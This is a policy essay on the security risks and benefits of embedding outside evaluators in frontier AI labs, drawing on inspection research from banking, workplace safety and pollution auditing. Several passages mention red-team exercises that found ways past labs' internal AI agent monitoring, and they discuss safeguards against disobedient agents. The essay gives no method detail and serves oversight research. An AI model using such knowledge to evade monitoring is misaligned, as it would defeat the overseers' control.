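For an American lab with American inspectors, this probably adds little to the risk of weight theft. Washington has many other ways to pressure a company it regulates and buys from. Foreign inspectors are a bigger concern. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A lab might reasonably ask which other European officials would see the results.

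### Rotation multiplies the people who know

Regulators rotate inspectors to prevent regulatory capture, the drift towards serving the firms they oversee. Rotation also increases the number of people who have learned a lab's secrets. If a lab hosts k inspectors at a time, and each stays for L years, then over T years:

**People who have had access = k × T / L**

Six posts with two-year tours therefore need 6 × 10 / 2 = 30 people over ten years. The table shows how this number changes with tour length. The last column counts the former inspectors who left recently enough to know something a rival would still want, assuming a secret stays valuable for two years.

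| Length of tour | People with access over ten years | Former inspectors with fresh secrets, at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 12 |
| 2 years | 30 | 6 |
| 5 years | 12 | 2 or 3 |

Rotation makes much less difference to the risk of weight theft. Former inspectors can't copy files once the lab has closed their accounts, so that risk depends mainly on the six who currently have access. The figure of 30 matters more for algorithmic secrets, which people remember after they leave.

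Rotating inspectors also affects the risk that a foreign service plants one. Suppose each new inspector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plant. If all six inspectors are replaced every two years, 30 people serve over ten years, and the chance that at least one is a plant is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. If the original six stay throughout, the chance is 0.6%, but a plant could then stay for all ten years instead of at most two.

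Lab employees also leave and are replaced. If 500 employees have weight-relevant access at any one time and stay three years on average, about 1,670 will have had it within ten years. The six inspectors serving at any one time equal 1.2% of the 500, and the 30 who serve over ten years would equal 1.8% of the 1,670. Rotation therefore raises the ratio of inspectors to employees with access by only about half, because inspectors leave sooner than employees do.

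### Later jobs at rivals

When inspectors leave their agency, a rival of the lab they inspected may offer them the best pay. American bank examiners can't join a bank for a year if they led its examination for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. This rule is meant to stop examiners from going easy on a future employer. A rule to protect secrets would instead restrict moves to competitors, because the examined bank already knows its own secrets but a competitor could exploit them, as happened when Bansal joined Goldman and used secrets from the bank he used to examine.

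Such a rule is harder to write in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A former evaluator still has a duty to keep secrets, but a lab would struggle to prove that an idea came from its files rather than from the evaluator's own thinking. Lab employees move between rivals under the same law, and in far greater numbers. A lab that loses fifty researchers to competitors in a year probably loses more knowledge that way than it would through a few evaluators.

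### One team, several labs

An agency that rotates inspectors among labs needs fewer people. Suppose five labs each host six inspectors on two-year tours. If the agency hires new inspectors for every tour, it needs 150 people over ten years. If the same inspectors swap labs every two years, it needs only 30, but each will have worked inside all five labs by the end.

At least for a while, METR, a nonprofit that had about 30 staff in 2025, knew of weaknesses in the systems that two rival labs use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Updates* list a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which one of its staff looked for ways past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October, a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

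METR also knows what Anthropic redacted from the November assessment to keep it from competitors, and is now due to start work inside one of those competitors, OpenAI. Even an honest evaluator could give something away by asking OpenAI why it doesn't use a certain technique. METR has rules to prevent this kind of accidental disclosure. For example, it tells staff not to say that no lab can yet do a particular task, because that would reveal what METR has seen in private.

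A shared inspectorate also changes the odds of a breach. Suppose that each of five labs has its own inspecting agency, and that each agency independently has a 5% chance a year of losing its files. In a given year, the chance that at least one agency loses its files is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and the chance that all five do is about one in three million. If a single agency with the same 5% chance inspects all five labs, breaches are rarer, but each one exposes every lab. The average number of labs exposed per year is 0.25 in both cases.

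The shared agency could be safer if it spent the combined budget on better security. But it would attract more attackers, and a thief could combine the best ideas from all five labs. Whether the agency is shared hardly matters for weights as long as no copy leaves the labs.

An evaluator's ownership can change as well. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If a lab bought an evaluator that had worked for its competitors, it would then employ people who knew those competitors' secrets. Contracts could forbid them to use that knowledge, but would be difficult to enforce.

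### Who may turn an inspector away?

The right to reject an inspector protects a host against spies, including those sent by the inspectors' own government, but it can also weaken an inspection. The standard agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, let a state refuse a particular inspector. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced for the country. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director, called the move disproportionate and unprecedented.

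The agreements allow the director to refer repeated refusals to the agency's board if the refusals get in the way of inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object in advance to names on the list of inspectors, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it can't have a listed inspector taken off the team.

OpenAI's right to approve each Transluce employee has no published limit of either kind. A lab could sensibly reject one evaluator over an undisclosed foreign payment, but the public should want to know if it rejected three in a row without giving reasons.

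### The OpenAI dismissals

Lab employees can also leak to evaluators, or be accused of it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

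Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI models. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denies this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

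Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still send it a document the company meant to withhold. Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing candour. None of the published accusations involves passing secrets to a competitor or a foreign government. METR is bound to keep labs' secrets, so a disclosure to it is far less dangerous than one to a rival.

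The dismissals may still affect security, because evaluators learn a lot from employees who volunteer information. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had discouraged staff from speaking freely. An engineer who knows that former employees still have working passwords might now hesitate to tell an evaluator, especially without written permission.

In a related dispute in banking, an inspector was the source of the leak. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. The recordings became public in 2014, and in some of them her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. Segarra sued, claiming that the Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman. The Fed denied it, and she lost in court. The leak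 broke the confidentiality that supervision depends on, but it gave the public a rare chance to hear how bank examiners behaved in private.

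## How could inspectors make a lab more secure?

To make a lab more secure, an inspector has to examine its defences, find a weakness, get the company to fix it and check that the fix works. Like any extra insider, the inspector adds some risk just by having access, even if none of this happens. Inspection may still be worthwhile, because a lab left to itself may spend less on security than everyone else would want.

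### Why a lab may spend too little

A lab pays the whole cost of protecting its weights but suffers only part of the harm if someone steals them. If a criminal group uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss. Brundage and colleagues say more generally that people outside frontier AI companies bear risks they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

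Suppose a security measure costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 5% to 4%. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. On average, the measure saves the lab $50 million a year, so a lab that counts only its own losses will reject it. But it saves the lab and everyone else a combined $500 million a year, five times its cost.

The same reasoning gives the amount of risk a lab will accept. Suppose the risk starts at 10% a year, and each extra $50 million of annual spending halves it. The lab should stop when the next dollar saves it only a dollar. If h is the cost of halving the risk and L is the loss that the lab takes into account, it stops at:

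**Remaining risk = h / (L × ln 2)**

With L at $5 billion, the lab spends about $140 million a year and accepts a risk of 1.4%. If it counted the full $50 billion of harm, it would spend about $306 million and accept a risk of 0.14%. In this example, the lab accepts ten times the risk because it bears only a tenth of the harm. These dollar figures are invented, and in practice each halving of the risk probably costs more than the last, which would narrow the gap.

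A lab may bear only a small share of the harm when its model is stolen. It may never notice the theft, and so lose no customers over it. It also replaces its models every few months, so a stolen copy soon stops competing with its best product, though a criminal could keep using the copy for years.

Labs do have their own reasons to protect their weights, which are their most valuable asset. If a theft became public, a lab could lose government contracts and face stricter regulation. Some executives also care about harm to others. It is therefore plausible but unproven that labs underinvest in security. RAND found in 2024 that labs had not finished several urgent and fairly quick security measures. That is consistent with underinvestment, but young, fast-growing companies might simply not have got to them yet.

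Although inspectors can't change who bears the harm from poor security, they can give the company more reason to prevent it by reporting neglect to people who would object, such as directors or officials.

### From a claim to a repair

An inspector can start by checking a company's claim about itself. If a lab says that only 50 people can copy the weights, the inspector can ask for the list of accounts with that permission and count them. OpenAI wants outside assessors to check its safety claims similarly. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one question for assessors is whether staff followed the conditions of a safety case, a structured argument that the company is managing a particular risk adequately.

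This kind of check fails if inspectors see only what the company has prepared for them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its Slack, the chat tool its staff use. Engineers might complain there about a security rule that everyone ignores. Von Arx also said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

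The assessor Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo with a concern, it must involve OpenAI before discussing the substance. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees. This helps when assessors already know whom to ask for, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to report a problem without management finding out.

The closest to direct evidence that embedding helps is the three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, which found several new vulnerabilities, some since fixed, according to METR (2026). A skilled outsider with access can evidently find new problems quickly. But nobody knows how much the exercise reduced the risk of weight theft, if at all, because a thief might never have used those vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's own staff might have found them a month later.

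A lab can also hire specialists to attack its network, as RAND recommended, without embedding anyone. These specialists may well be better than a resident inspector at finding faults. But they usually report to the managers who hired them, and those managers can ignore their findings more easily than those of an inspector who also reports to someone else.

Who receives the report matters a great deal. The similar exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026 produced a 61-page internal report that went to researchers and security staff, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Researchers and security staff are the right people to fix a bug, but they may not have the power to delay a product or pay for a new system.

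Under terms it negotiated with OpenAI, Transluce can appeal disagreements over access or redactions to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns to the committee directly. It is unknown whether the committee would overrule the executives based on what an evaluator tells it.

Officials outside the company may never see the full findings. Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version of METR's November report. The committee's chair asked again on 4 December, this time offering to keep it confidential. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that Anthropic may have commercial reasons not to publish the material but says these don't prevent it from showing the committee in private. Byrne gave the company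 until 11 December. A report about weaknesses in Anthropic's security would probably be even harder to obtain.

Evaluators who can't order a lab to fix a flaw can pressure it to do so by threatening to publish. Researchers do this with ordinary software, often giving the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they release the details. OpenAI's principles for assessors also give labs time to fix problems before publication. But the threat is weaker when the flaw could let someone steal a frontier model, because no responsible evaluator would publish the details before it was fixed. An evaluator could still announce that a serious flaw had gone unfixed for 90 days, without describing it, if its agreement with the lab allowed that.

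The last step is for inspectors to confirm the repair. OpenAI told METR it had patched all the vulnerabilities from the summer exercise that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders have only its word for it. A company can sincerely believe it has fixed a problem when it has fixed only the example the tester showed it.

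Even a good repair may not last. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They recommend new reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated checks of whatever changes fastest. A resident inspector has an advantage over a visiting one here only if they stay long enough. An inspector can find a fault in three weeks, but that is often too short to see it fixed and test the result.

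### Do today's evaluators look at security?

No current embedded evaluator has a published remit to check how well a lab protects its model weights from human thieves. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, and safeguards are measures that stop it from doing harm or detect its attempts.

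Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants outside assessors to test how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the closed-off environments where agents run. These tests overlap somewhat with security testing. An access control that stops a disobedient agent from copying a file may also stop a disobedient engineer, and a thief using an agent under a stolen password might set off the same alarms as an agent acting on its own. But an evaluator who looks only at agents won't learn whether someone could bribe an administrator or walk out with a disk.

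METR's remit at Anthropic is broader and less definite. Dario Amodei, whom Gyges quotes, wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps to its "safety practices and commitments", report any incidents and help judge whether its models and training methods are aligned. Anthropic's safety policy includes promises to protect its weights, so METR could reasonably treat those promises as commitments to verify. But Anthropic described the work in October as risk assessment and didn't mention protection against theft. METR's own list of its work doesn't include reviewing how well a lab guards its weights against people, although the March exercise did cover some security systems.

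Accenture's remit looks narrower on this point. Anthropic says the partnership will include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators in general to verify safety commitments and identify blind spots, and that work could extend to security. Accenture has a large cybersecurity business and could presumably supply security specialists if Anthropic asked.

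Brundage and colleagues list information security, including model theft, as one of four categories of risk that auditors of frontier AI should cover. Under their proposal, auditors would check a company's claims about security and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

These agreements may leave out security because the present evaluators are mainly experts in how models behave, and because a lab has good reason to limit how many people learn where its defences are weak. Labs also pay for separate security audits and tests. But because the agreements don't cover security, the current teams may add insiders without doing much to prevent theft.

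A rough calculation shows how much the remit matters. An inspector removes a particular weakness only if all four steps succeed, so the chance of removing it is the four steps' chances multiplied together. The chances in the table are guesses.

| Step | Evaluator studying alignment | Evaluator studying security | Security inspector with legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the right system | 5% | 50% | 50% |
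| Finds the fault | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gets the lab to act | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Makes sure the repair works | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| All four | 0.9% | 8.8% | 20% |

If faults that an inspector could find account for 40% of the theft risk, the alignment evaluator would cut the total risk by about 0.35%, the evaluator whose remit includes security by about 3.5%, and the one who also has legal authority by about 8%. On these guesses, adding security to the remit multiplies the benefit by ten, and then adding legal authority slightly more than doubles it. The alignment evaluator might cut the risk further if hosting outsiders led the lab to tidy up its permissions, but this effect is hard to measure.

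### Warnings from intelligence agencies

A government inspector could also tell a lab about threats it can't see. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has been studying the lab's staff, or that the service's hackers have found a way into software the lab uses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that American agencies should look for such operations and quickly warn the companies through classified and unclassified channels. It cites existing schemes for other industries, including one that gives operators of critical infrastructure classified briefings on threats.

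Those schemes don't require a resident inspector, because an agency can brief a few lab employees who hold security clearances or send an urgent warning by phone. An inspector with a clearance who already knows the lab's network might still make the warnings more useful. If an agency learns that hackers have tampered with a supplier's software, the inspector may know which of the lab's machines run it and whether any of them can reach the weights.

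An inspector who knows about a threat may still not be allowed to describe it to the engineer who could stop it, because agencies protect their sources. Lab staff, particularly those with family abroad, may also speak less openly to an inspector in regular contact with intelligence officers. Most private evaluators can't give this kind of warning at all, because they lack both the clearances and the information.

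The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading labs, says outside assessors may be especially helpful with tests in classified areas, where a company may lack the data or expertise. The Forum was discussing model tests, but the same reasoning applies to foreign spies, because even a rich company knows far less about them than its government does.

### Support for the lab's own security staff

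A lab's security staff often know what is wrong before any inspector arrives, but struggle to get other people to accept the cost of fixing it, much of which comes from slower work. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, and requiring two people to approve each use of the model weights slows that research by 1%. The delay costs roughly $100 million a year, probably much more than the software that enforces the rule. The head of research will notice the delay every week, but won't see any theft the rule prevents.

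An inspector can strengthen a security chief's case for a missing security rule without discovering anything new. Once the inspector reports the gap to the board, an executive who still opposes the rule has to give a reason in writing. That document will be embarrassing, and perhaps legally damaging, if a theft follows. The security chief can also warn executives that they will have to explain a refusal to the inspector, which may work better than repeating the same request every year.

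*The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Those warnings were about the models' behaviour, but the report suggests that an inspector's support for security staff could matter. A supervisor with the power to delay a release, as Wills proposes, would be a much stronger ally to those staff than an evaluator who can only write a report.

This route depends on staff being able to speak candidly to inspectors. A list of approved employees makes that harder, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October may too, whatever the reasons for it. Managers may also fund whatever inspectors mention and neglect the rest. If the inspectors know a lot about AI agents and little about office security, the staff who guard the building may find it harder to get money.

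### Too few people and too little power

Gyges thinks METR is far too small to oversee Anthropic. METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them evaluate models. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so Gyges argues that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

That is right about continuous oversight of a whole company but less persuasive about a security audit, because auditors don't have to watch everyone. Two people could compare the list of people allowed to access the weights with the list of people who need to, and the exercise at OpenAI took only two outsiders. METR can also grow. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though it has many other plans for the money. For security, a shortage of the right expertise may be a bigger problem than a shortage of people.

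Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't opt out of its regulator. One reply is that expelling METR would attract attention, and Anthropic has given up its veto over what METR publishes. But a company can obstruct an evaluator without expelling it, for instance by answering questions slowly. Threatening to publish also gives METR less leverage over security than over a model's behaviour, so its lack of authority matters more when it inspects security than when it judges whether a model is safe.

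### Friends, funders and shared offices

The criticism Gyges considers most serious is that METR isn't independent. Besides the social ties it discloses, METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. METR also accepts free use of labs' models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

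None of this proves that METR has softened a finding. Gyges calls its staff professional and candid, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, most recently over whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Friendship might influence a security finding less than it would a judgement about a model's hidden aims, because checking whether a former employee's password still works leaves little room for interpretation. Friendship could still affect which questions an evaluator asks and how hard they press for a repair that would delay a friend's project.

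Close ties also affect security directly. An engineer may admit a problem to a friend at METR that they would not mention to a stranger from the government. But a shared office and overlapping friendships create more chances for confidential information to slip out, in either direction.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Brundage and colleagues want broader rules, including mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They would also create a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These rules would help with conflicts arising from money and future jobs, but probably no rule could do much about friendships in a field this small.

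### Paperwork and false assurance

Inspections take up the time of people who would otherwise be protecting the lab, though the burden looks light so far. The OpenAI exercise involved interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. If each interview took two hours, they would have used about three working days of staff time in total. Finding documents and answering follow-up questions would add to this, and a permanent inspectorate that required many reports could take up far more time.

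Worse, the lab might start focusing on the inspectors' list. Security staff might perfect the records that inspectors ask for and neglect an unusual weakness that isn't on any form. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". One remedy is for inspectors to spend more time trying to break in and less time reading policies, since a successful attack reveals a real weakness whether or not anyone had listed it. But these tests require more skilled inspectors, and often more access.

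False assurance could do more harm than paperwork does. A minister who hears that evaluators have employee-like access at Anthropic may assume that somebody has checked whether a spy could steal the model. Executives may also become less careful about security. If inspectors removed 3.5% of the theft risk but their presence led the lab to put off work that would have removed 5%, the lab would be less secure even with honest inspectors.

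The companies and evaluators have tried to discourage this. Anthropic says that evaluators don't reduce its responsibility for safety, and Transluce says its work can't replace other forms of oversight. Rein and Kaufman state that their exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring system only as it stood on and before 21 July, and didn't evaluate the changes then under way. Evaluators who haven't examined protection against theft could also say so at the top of each report, without revealing the lab's secrets.

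## Has on-site inspection changed behaviour in other industries?

Nobody has measured whether inspectors make an AI lab more secure. The best substitute is research comparing factories and banks that got more scrutiny with similar ones that got less. Inspection changed behaviour in all of the main studies, though the size of the effect varied considerably. But none of those firms was defending itself against an intelligent thief, and evidence from industries that do face one is much weaker.

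### Workplace safety in California

It is hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt. Injury rates also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes. California offers a way around both problems, because from 1996 to 2006 its workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect.

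*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that had not been picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% (plausible range 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or drove firms out of business.

The comparison was less clean than the title suggests, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its random sample. They chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. In a review with the same title, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence "moderate" for this reason. Its reviewers were still confident that inspections explained at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends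 before the inspections.

Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the benefit lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. Levine also explained why they counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Similarly, an AI lab that reported more security incidents in the year after inspectors arrived might just be looking harder for them.

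Federal inspections seem to have a similar effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. It estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would do the most good. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a government would gain little by choosing which to inspect, but it might gain a lot by choosing which systems to inspect first.

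### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The inspectors in California worked for the state, whereas today's evaluators at AI labs are more like the pollution auditors of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The rules looked strict, because an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

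In practice, factories could shop around for a favourable report. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking all the required measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the results.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 factories. About half the factories carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more.

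Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Reports on particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, were especially misleading. Auditors said 7% of factories exceeded the limit, but 59% did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to make a mid-ranked factory cleaner than 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. An honest report could expose them to the regulator's harshest penalties, including having their electricity cut off.

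Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that hadn't chosen or paid them. This suggests the old system produced false reports mainly because of its incentives, not because it attracted unusually dishonest people.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. Repeating an auditor's measurements, for example, does little good if a factory can still reward leniency with next year's contract.

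AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, so the arrangement could resemble Gujarat's old system. METR and Transluce take no payment from the labs they are embedded in, which removes one source of pressure. But the labs still choose them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that a second team will routinely repeat part of the inspectors' work.

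Security is also harder to check than pollution. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent security teams may find entirely different weaknesses in the same network. Different findings therefore wouldn't show that either team had been lenient.

### Savings banks that lost their supervisors

In 1983, the office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The stated reason, better transport links, was unrelated to the condition of the banks. Of the 48 supervision staff, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 savings banks between them.

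*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) used this accident to measure what supervision adds to written rules. Federally chartered savings banks elsewhere had to follow the same rules but kept their supervisors. Banks without supervisors took more risks, became more likely to fail, and cost taxpayers more when they failed.

An earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, describes how this happened. Over the two years after the move, the affected banks put a growing share of their assets into risky property investments. By the end of 1985, this share had risen over 7 percentage points more than at other savings banks. The average savings bank's own capital was only about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half the value of those extra investments could have wiped out that capital.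 The affected banks also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger.

Two comparisons suggest that the region's oil boom and bust does not explain the rise in risk. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared savings banks in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, two states that produced little oil. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had different supervisors, showed no similar rise in risk.

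In early 1986, other districts lent the Dallas office 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week campaign. The growth in risky investment stopped when they arrived. Their findings also contributed to more than 500 referrals to criminal prosecutors.

These outsiders had no previous knowledge of the banks, which suggests that inspectors don't have to be embedded in a company to be useful. A large visiting team with real powers may achieve much of the same effect as embedded inspectors, while leaving fewer people with continuous access to a lab. But the campaign had about one outsider for every two banks, which made it closer to an emergency measure than to ordinary visiting supervision.

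Savings banks resembled AI labs in that other people would bear much of the harm if things went wrong. The government insured the banks' deposits, so taxpayers paid when a bank failed. The study therefore supports the idea that outsiders can restrain a company that would otherwise take too much risk with other people's safety. But it measured the effect of losing experienced supervisors, and new ones at a lab would need time to become as effective.

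### Banks that get extra attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied the opposite case, in which banks get extra scrutiny. Supervisors focus more on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get extra scrutiny just because the other banks in its district are small. The researchers matched the largest banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower by size in their own districts.

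The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when their industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or make less money. Matching can't rule out every other difference between the two groups, but the result is consistent with the evidence from the savings banks.

All of these banks had supervisors, so the study measured the effect of increasing supervision, not of introducing it. The result is relevant to whether a lab with six evaluators would benefit from fifteen. It suggests that extra attention can still help, although nobody knows where the benefit would level off at a lab. Each extra evaluator with access to the weights would add to the insider risk.

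### Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank told regulators that it expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The regulators closed it that day. Federal Reserve examiners had been supervising the bank for years and had found some of its problems.

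Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, draws on the Federal Reserve's review of the collapse, its inspector general's report and many of the original supervisory documents. Tarullo identifies two main failings by examiners, who underestimated the most serious dangers and didn't follow through on the problems they did find.

The dangers were fairly easy to see. The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. For most of its last year, it had no chief risk officer. But the rules let the bank leave losses on those bonds out of its official capital figures, which stayed well above the legal minimum. According to Tarullo, the examiners focused almost entirely on the bank's process for managing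 the risk of running short of cash, rather than on how close it was to running short.

In July 2022, the bank fell short of a requirement to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. Its managers called the shortfall "operational", not real. The supervisors may have accepted this, and they took no action. When the bank's own models gave worrying results about interest rates and cash, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. The records don't show how much of the delay came from examiners being too patient and how much from their superiors demanding too much evidence before they would act.

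Tarullo doubts that examiners usually go easy on banks in the hope of a job there, and puts more weight on their careers inside the agency. Senior officials set priorities, which turn into a checklist. An examiner who works through the list is fairly safe from blame, while one who pursues a danger that isn't on it may run out of time or be overruled. If the bank learns that an examiner's superiors don't support them, it can ignore that examiner in future. The examiner would be risking immediate damage to their career to prevent a bank failure that is only a distant possibility.

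The same thing could happen at an AI lab. An inspector might confirm that the lab gives written approval for every request to access the weights, but never ask why 500 people need that access. Outsiders probably wouldn't notice. Tarullo points out that the public can't see when bank supervisors demand too little, although a bank knows when they demand too much.

One failure doesn't show that bank supervision is useless, because the public learns about the banks that fail under supervision but rarely about those that examiners saved. Tarullo reads the wider research as suggesting that supervision makes the banking system safer. But three of the 30 largest American banks failed within two months in 2023, so it isn't clear that supervision catches the worst problems.

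### Security rules in seven industries

Banks and factories mostly create their own risks. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on protection against thieves and saboteurs by comparing seven American security regimes. These cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, contractors with classified information and defence contractors with sensitive unclassified information.

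The RAND researchers could not tell which regime protects best, because there is too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are. They could compare only how the regimes worked and how well firms complied. They judged, without measuring it, that government-enforced standards are likely to give AI labs the most security.

The clearest evidence from other industries is that companies' own assurances are unreliable. The Pentagon used to let defence contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. The problems included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and poor protection of sensitive information. The Pentagon responded by requiring many contractors to pass an independent assessment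 before winning a contract.

Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment at first. When they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

These audits counted missing safeguards, not thefts. Multifactor authentication surely makes a contractor harder to break into with a stolen password, but Mitch and colleagues give no figures showing that successful attacks on defence contractors or anyone else fell after outside assessments began. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because attackers' methods keep changing and victims don't discover every theft.

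Outside checks can be poor too. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious faults sometimes passed. The number of investigators enforcing the health rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. Officials did not revise their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and the law authorising the chemical programme expired in 2023. Inspections of AI labs could also weaken or end if a new government lost interest in them.

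### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests security more directly. At least once every three years, it has a team carry out a mock attack on each nuclear power plant. The attackers use laser weapons and try to reach equipment whose destruction could damage the reactor, so a plant can fail even if its paperwork is flawless.

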